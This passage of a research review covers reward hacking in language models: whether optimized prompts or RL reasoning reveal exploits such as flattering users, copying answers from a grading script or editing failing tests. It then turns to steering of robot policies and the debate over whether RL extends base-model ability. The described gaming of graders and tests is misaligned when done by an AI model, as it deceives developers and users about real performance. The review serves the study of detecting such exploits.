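Both methods learned to exploit the rewards. For answers that used the exploit, the researchers checked whether the prompt, or the reinforcement-learning model's reasoning before its answer, stated the strategy. In Word Chain, at similar rates of hacking, the prompts stated it in 93% of cases when the researchers had asked for exploits, while the reasoning stated it in 1%.

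The request accounts for part of the 93%. Without it, only one run in Word Chain hacked frequently, and its prompts stated the strategy in 32% of cases. In Hinted MMLU, the request made almost no difference to how often the prompts stated the hack. The results also depend on the judge, because written reasoning is often ambiguous. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge on a sample, the two disagreed about 18.0% of the reasoning texts but only 4.2% of the prompts. The researchers estimate that Claude Opus 5 would raise the figure for reasoning in Targeted Sycophancy from 45% to about 75% among the models that hacked most, which would still be clearly below the figure for prompts.

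Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. More complicated exploits, such as those in coding tasks, often require a plan that appears in the written reasoning. For those, Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to be more revealing than the reasoning.

### Removing the exploit from the prompt

Once a prompt states the exploit, someone can delete it. The researchers asked another language model to remove the offending instructions and keep the rest. These are the averages for Word Chain:

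| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| As optimized | 0.392 | 0.470 |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 0.492 | 0.247 |
| Edited with only a general definition of hacking | 0.412 | 0.434 |

The general definition hardly helped because the editor didn't know that users had asked for criticism, so an instruction to leave out criticism looked harmless. A readable prompt is useful only if the reader knows what the model is supposed to do.

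Even a careful reader can miss indirect instructions in a prompt. One prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the answer from the script more often. Another recommended technical jargon, and the model then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. A prompt may also omit an exploit that the model already uses. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticized itself whatever the prompt, so the optimizer had no reason to mention self-criticism.

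Long prompts are harder to check, but many of their instructions have little effect on the reward. The researchers could cut prompts to less than half their original length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shortened prompts still stated the exploit.

### Preventing an exploit or making it readable

A small set of changes can still be hard to interpret. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, compared with about 3,000 bytes for 500 words of English. But a person reading the 500 words could find an instruction to flatter trusting users, and couldn't tell from the 13 numbers alone whether they make a model do the same.

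Trusted directions are meant to prevent exploitation without anyone having to identify the exploit. If they fail, the developer may see only a rising proxy reward, with no explanation of what changed. Prompt optimization does little to stop an exploit, especially when the optimizer is searching for one, but it often produces a description that a person can check and edit.

That openness comes with lower performance. In two of the three settings, no prompt achieved as much proxy reward as reinforcement learning did, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls. Some of reinforcement learning's extra reward may have come from exploitation, so the gap doesn't measure how much useful ability was lost.

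Developers can also use the two methods together. Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, which raised the prompts' average reward in Word Chain by 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can use this approach to turn some of what the trained model learned into readable instructions.

They also suggest using the prompts to find flaws in a reward before training on it. In Word Chain, for example, a prompt that tells the model to avoid criticism shows that the grader reads the commentary. The developer can then remove the commentary before grading, so that leaving out criticism no longer raises the score.

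## What a policy cannot reach when it is restricted

In image reconstruction, if a generator can't produce the true picture, some error remains no matter how thoroughly its outputs are searched. Restricting a policy similarly prevents it from reaching some good behavior. Nobody has a perfect policy to measure this loss against, so researchers train the same starting policy with and without the restriction and compare the results. Robotics experiments provide the clearest comparisons because people can check success directly.

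### Steering a frozen robot policy

Many robot policies are diffusion models trained to imitate human demonstrations. Such a policy takes camera images, joint positions and a vector of random noise, and turns the noise into a short sequence of movements. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) freeze such a policy and train a much smaller network to choose the noise. With this method, called *diffusion steering*, the robot still makes only movements that the frozen policy can produce.

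Practice on a real robot is slow, so the method is designed to learn more from each attempt. It trains one network to estimate the value of movements and a second to predict that value directly from the noise. Many noise vectors lead to nearly the same movement, so one attempt provides information about all of them. On one simulated task, this halved the practice needed.

After about 40 practice episodes, steering raised a robot arm's success rate at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10. A standard reinforcement-learning method that started from the same demonstrations never succeeded. Steering also improved π0, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters, from 5 to 18 successes in 20 attempts at switching on a toaster.

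Even a single noise vector, used at every decision, can improve a frozen policy. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) searched for one such vector per task and beat random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. In a simulated obstacle course, some vectors produced a route absent from the demonstrations, so a frozen policy can behave in ways its training data don't show. Vectors can also produce bad behavior: while looking for one that made a robot pick up blocks reliably, the researchers found another that made it miss 48 times out of 50.

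### Where steering stalls

To measure how much the restriction hurts performance, *RFS* (Su, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) adds a second control to steering. Its network chooses the noise and also adds a small correction to the finished movement, so the robot can make movements outside the frozen policy's range. The table shows success rates in simulation with a multi-fingered hand. ReinFlow fine-tunes the whole policy.

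| Task | Frozen policy | Steering | ReinFlow | Steering and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 49.5% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 89.9% |
| Pick and place | 36.7% | 69.2% | 46.2% | 93.9% |
| Packing | 30.0% | 63.9% | 10.0% | 78.1% |
| Push, then grasp | 13.1% | 43.0% | 39.8% | 72.1% |
| Stacking | 6.0% | 13.5% | 59.0% | 95.1% |
| Pouring | 15.0% | 26.8% | 32.0% | 87.3% |

The correction adds 14 to 29 points on the first four tasks, but 82 on stacking and 61 on pouring. Both need precise movements, and the frozen policy rarely succeeded at either. ReinFlow is not restricted in this way but did worse than steering on four of the six tasks, so a method that can reach a good policy won't necessarily learn one. ReinFlow's figures are uncertain because the paper's text gives different ones for several tasks.

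Steering can also stall because the search fails. On a simulated task with π0, steering made no progress when it had to choose all 1,600 noise values separately, yet more than half of 200 random fixed noise vectors beat the ordinary policy, so the policy was capable of good behavior. By contrast, Patil, Biza and colleagues found no fixed vector that improved on random noise on Square, a simulated task in which a robot fits a square nut onto a peg. But Wagenmaker and colleagues reached nearly perfect performance on Square by choosing new noise at each decision.

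Four household tasks in *Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are also hard to interpret. The starting policy never managed to load a coffee maker, fold jeans, put a flower in a vase or put toy cars in a drawer, and steering didn't help. However, the researchers tested only a version that learned from 50 recorded demonstrations per task, and they stopped its training early because it became unstable. Each result comes from only ten attempts. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten about 60% of the time, so zero successes don't prove that a behavior is out of reach.

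Their own method succeeded on all four tasks. It trains one small network to imitate the frozen policy and a copy of that network to imitate the demonstrations. At every denoising step, it adds part of the difference between the two networks' outputs to the frozen policy's output. This can push the robot towards movements that the frozen policy would almost never make. Across twelve tasks, the method raised the success rate by an average of 55 percentage points.

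### Full fine-tuning and a second control

*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison with full fine-tuning. Its method trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a movement. It then generates many movements for the same situation, scores them with the critic, and adjusts every denoising step to favor those that score higher. This requires a lot of computation but no extra robot practice.

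Each method started from the same imitation policy, which succeeded at most 50% of the time, and received no demonstrations during reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning succeeded almost every time on several difficult tasks, including one in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Steering did poorly on kitchen tasks, where the starting policy covered too few useful movements, and on tasks that needed high precision. Part of the gap may come from unstable training, since steering sometimes collapsed even after careful tuning. Full fine-tuning was weaker on some tasks with a robotic hand, where small corrections to the finished movement worked well.

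A second control inside the frozen policy helps less consistently. *Beyond Noise Steering* (Zhang, Sun and Xiu, 2026) trains a network that chooses the noise and also shifts the policy's internal values. On Can, a simulated task of moving a drinks can, this reached about 99% success, compared with about 90% for choosing the noise alone (steering). On easier tasks, steering did nearly as well, and the main benefit of the second control was faster learning. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), steering's final success ranged from 66% to 99% over eight simulated tasks, with four below 80%. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which studies robots that must act while their policy is still computing, found that steering improved much faster than learned corrections.

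### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Language models have no excluded region of this kind, because they give nearly every string some probability. But training can directly reward only answers the model produces. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

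The usual test is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can solve fewer problems.

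In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 128 attempts, the base model was about 9 points ahead on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. In another comparison, on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more.

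A high pass@k can also come from lucky guesses. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes the tests is much harder.

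*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation. If the base model gives a correct answer zero probability, training never samples that answer and so cannot reward it. Real models rarely give exactly zero, so the paper also counts answers as out of reach when their probability is very small. By this measure, training brought some new correct answers within reach but usually put more out of reach.

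*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. After training, the model solved some kinds of problem that it had previously failed in every attempt. It improved most where it had been weak, but on some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k fell at large k. *ProRL* also regularly reset the reference for its KL penalty, as Ackermann and colleagues did in one experiment.

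Training in stages can reach a solution that the base model almost never produces. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole problem once in 10 billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the model solves the whole problem about once in 165 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it.

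A controlled experiment from December 2025 supports this explanation. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each had been trained on. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. Models transferred to a new kind of context only if they had some earlier exposure to it.

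Work from 2026 supports both sides of the dispute. The large gain that Morris and colleagues got from training only 13 parameters is easier to explain if the model already had most of the necessary ability. But reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a policy. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues found that full fine-tuning led a robot policy to movements outside its demonstrations, and that the policy kept several ways of completing a task.

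Current evidence is consistent with a limit that depends on how the policy is trained. Short runs on a fixed set of problems mostly make the policy more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, while longer runs on increasingly difficult problems can add new ones. The main language-model experiments in this dispute used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit for the much larger models of 2026.

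### The same limit on skills and exploits

A restriction based on the base model excludes improbable behavior, whether good or bad. In an earlier example, a coding model wrote a correct fix once in 100,000 attempts and edited the failing test once in 1,000. A training sample of 16,000 attempts at such tasks will contain about 16 edited tests, but has only a 15% chance of containing a correct fix. A KL budget of 10 nats sets nearly the same threshold, at a probability of about one in 22,000.

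The table shows what would probably happen with this amount of training if both behaviors earn the same reward.

| Correct fix under the base model | Edited test under the base model | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | The model learns the fix and never finds the exploit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | The model learns the exploit and probably misses the fix |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Training rewards both |
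| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | Training finds neither, and the reward doesn't rise |

The restriction separates skill from exploitation only in the first row. In the second row, it does the opposite of what the developer wants. Drawing 100 times as many attempts would produce about 16 correct fixes, but also about 1,600 edited tests. Training in stages makes exploits reachable as well as solutions, including a ten-step exploit once each step is common enough.

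In robots, too, the freedom that lets a policy improve also lets it exploit errors. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues found that the basic version of their full fine-tuning exploited mistakes in the critic, especially when the critic worked from camera images. The reward also subtracted a point for each time step that a task remained unfinished, and the policy learned to finish faster when it succeeded. But its success rate stopped rising on one task and fluctuated on another.

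Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that steering gives some protection here, but only as long as the noise stays typical. When the frozen policy and the critic learn from the same recorded data, the policy then mostly proposes movements like those in the data, where the critic should be more accurate.

Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues instead kept full fine-tuning and made the training signal more reliable. They trained the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. They also used several critics and ignored a movement unless every critic scored it above average or every critic scored it below. If three critics score a movement 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 above average, training uses the lowest figure, 0.2. If one scores it below average and the others above, training ignores the movement. These changes stabilized training without holding the policy close to its starting point, but an error shared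 by all the critics would still distort the training signal.

A developer can also make the wanted behavior more probable before optimizing. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended the set of problems it could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. Demonstrations have a similar effect on robots, but ordinary fine-tuning on a few of them can damage other skills. When Ning and colleagues disturbed their robots mid-task, success fell by 15.8 points after low-rank fine-tuning on the demonstrations, but by only 7.8 points with their method, which leaves the original policy unchanged.
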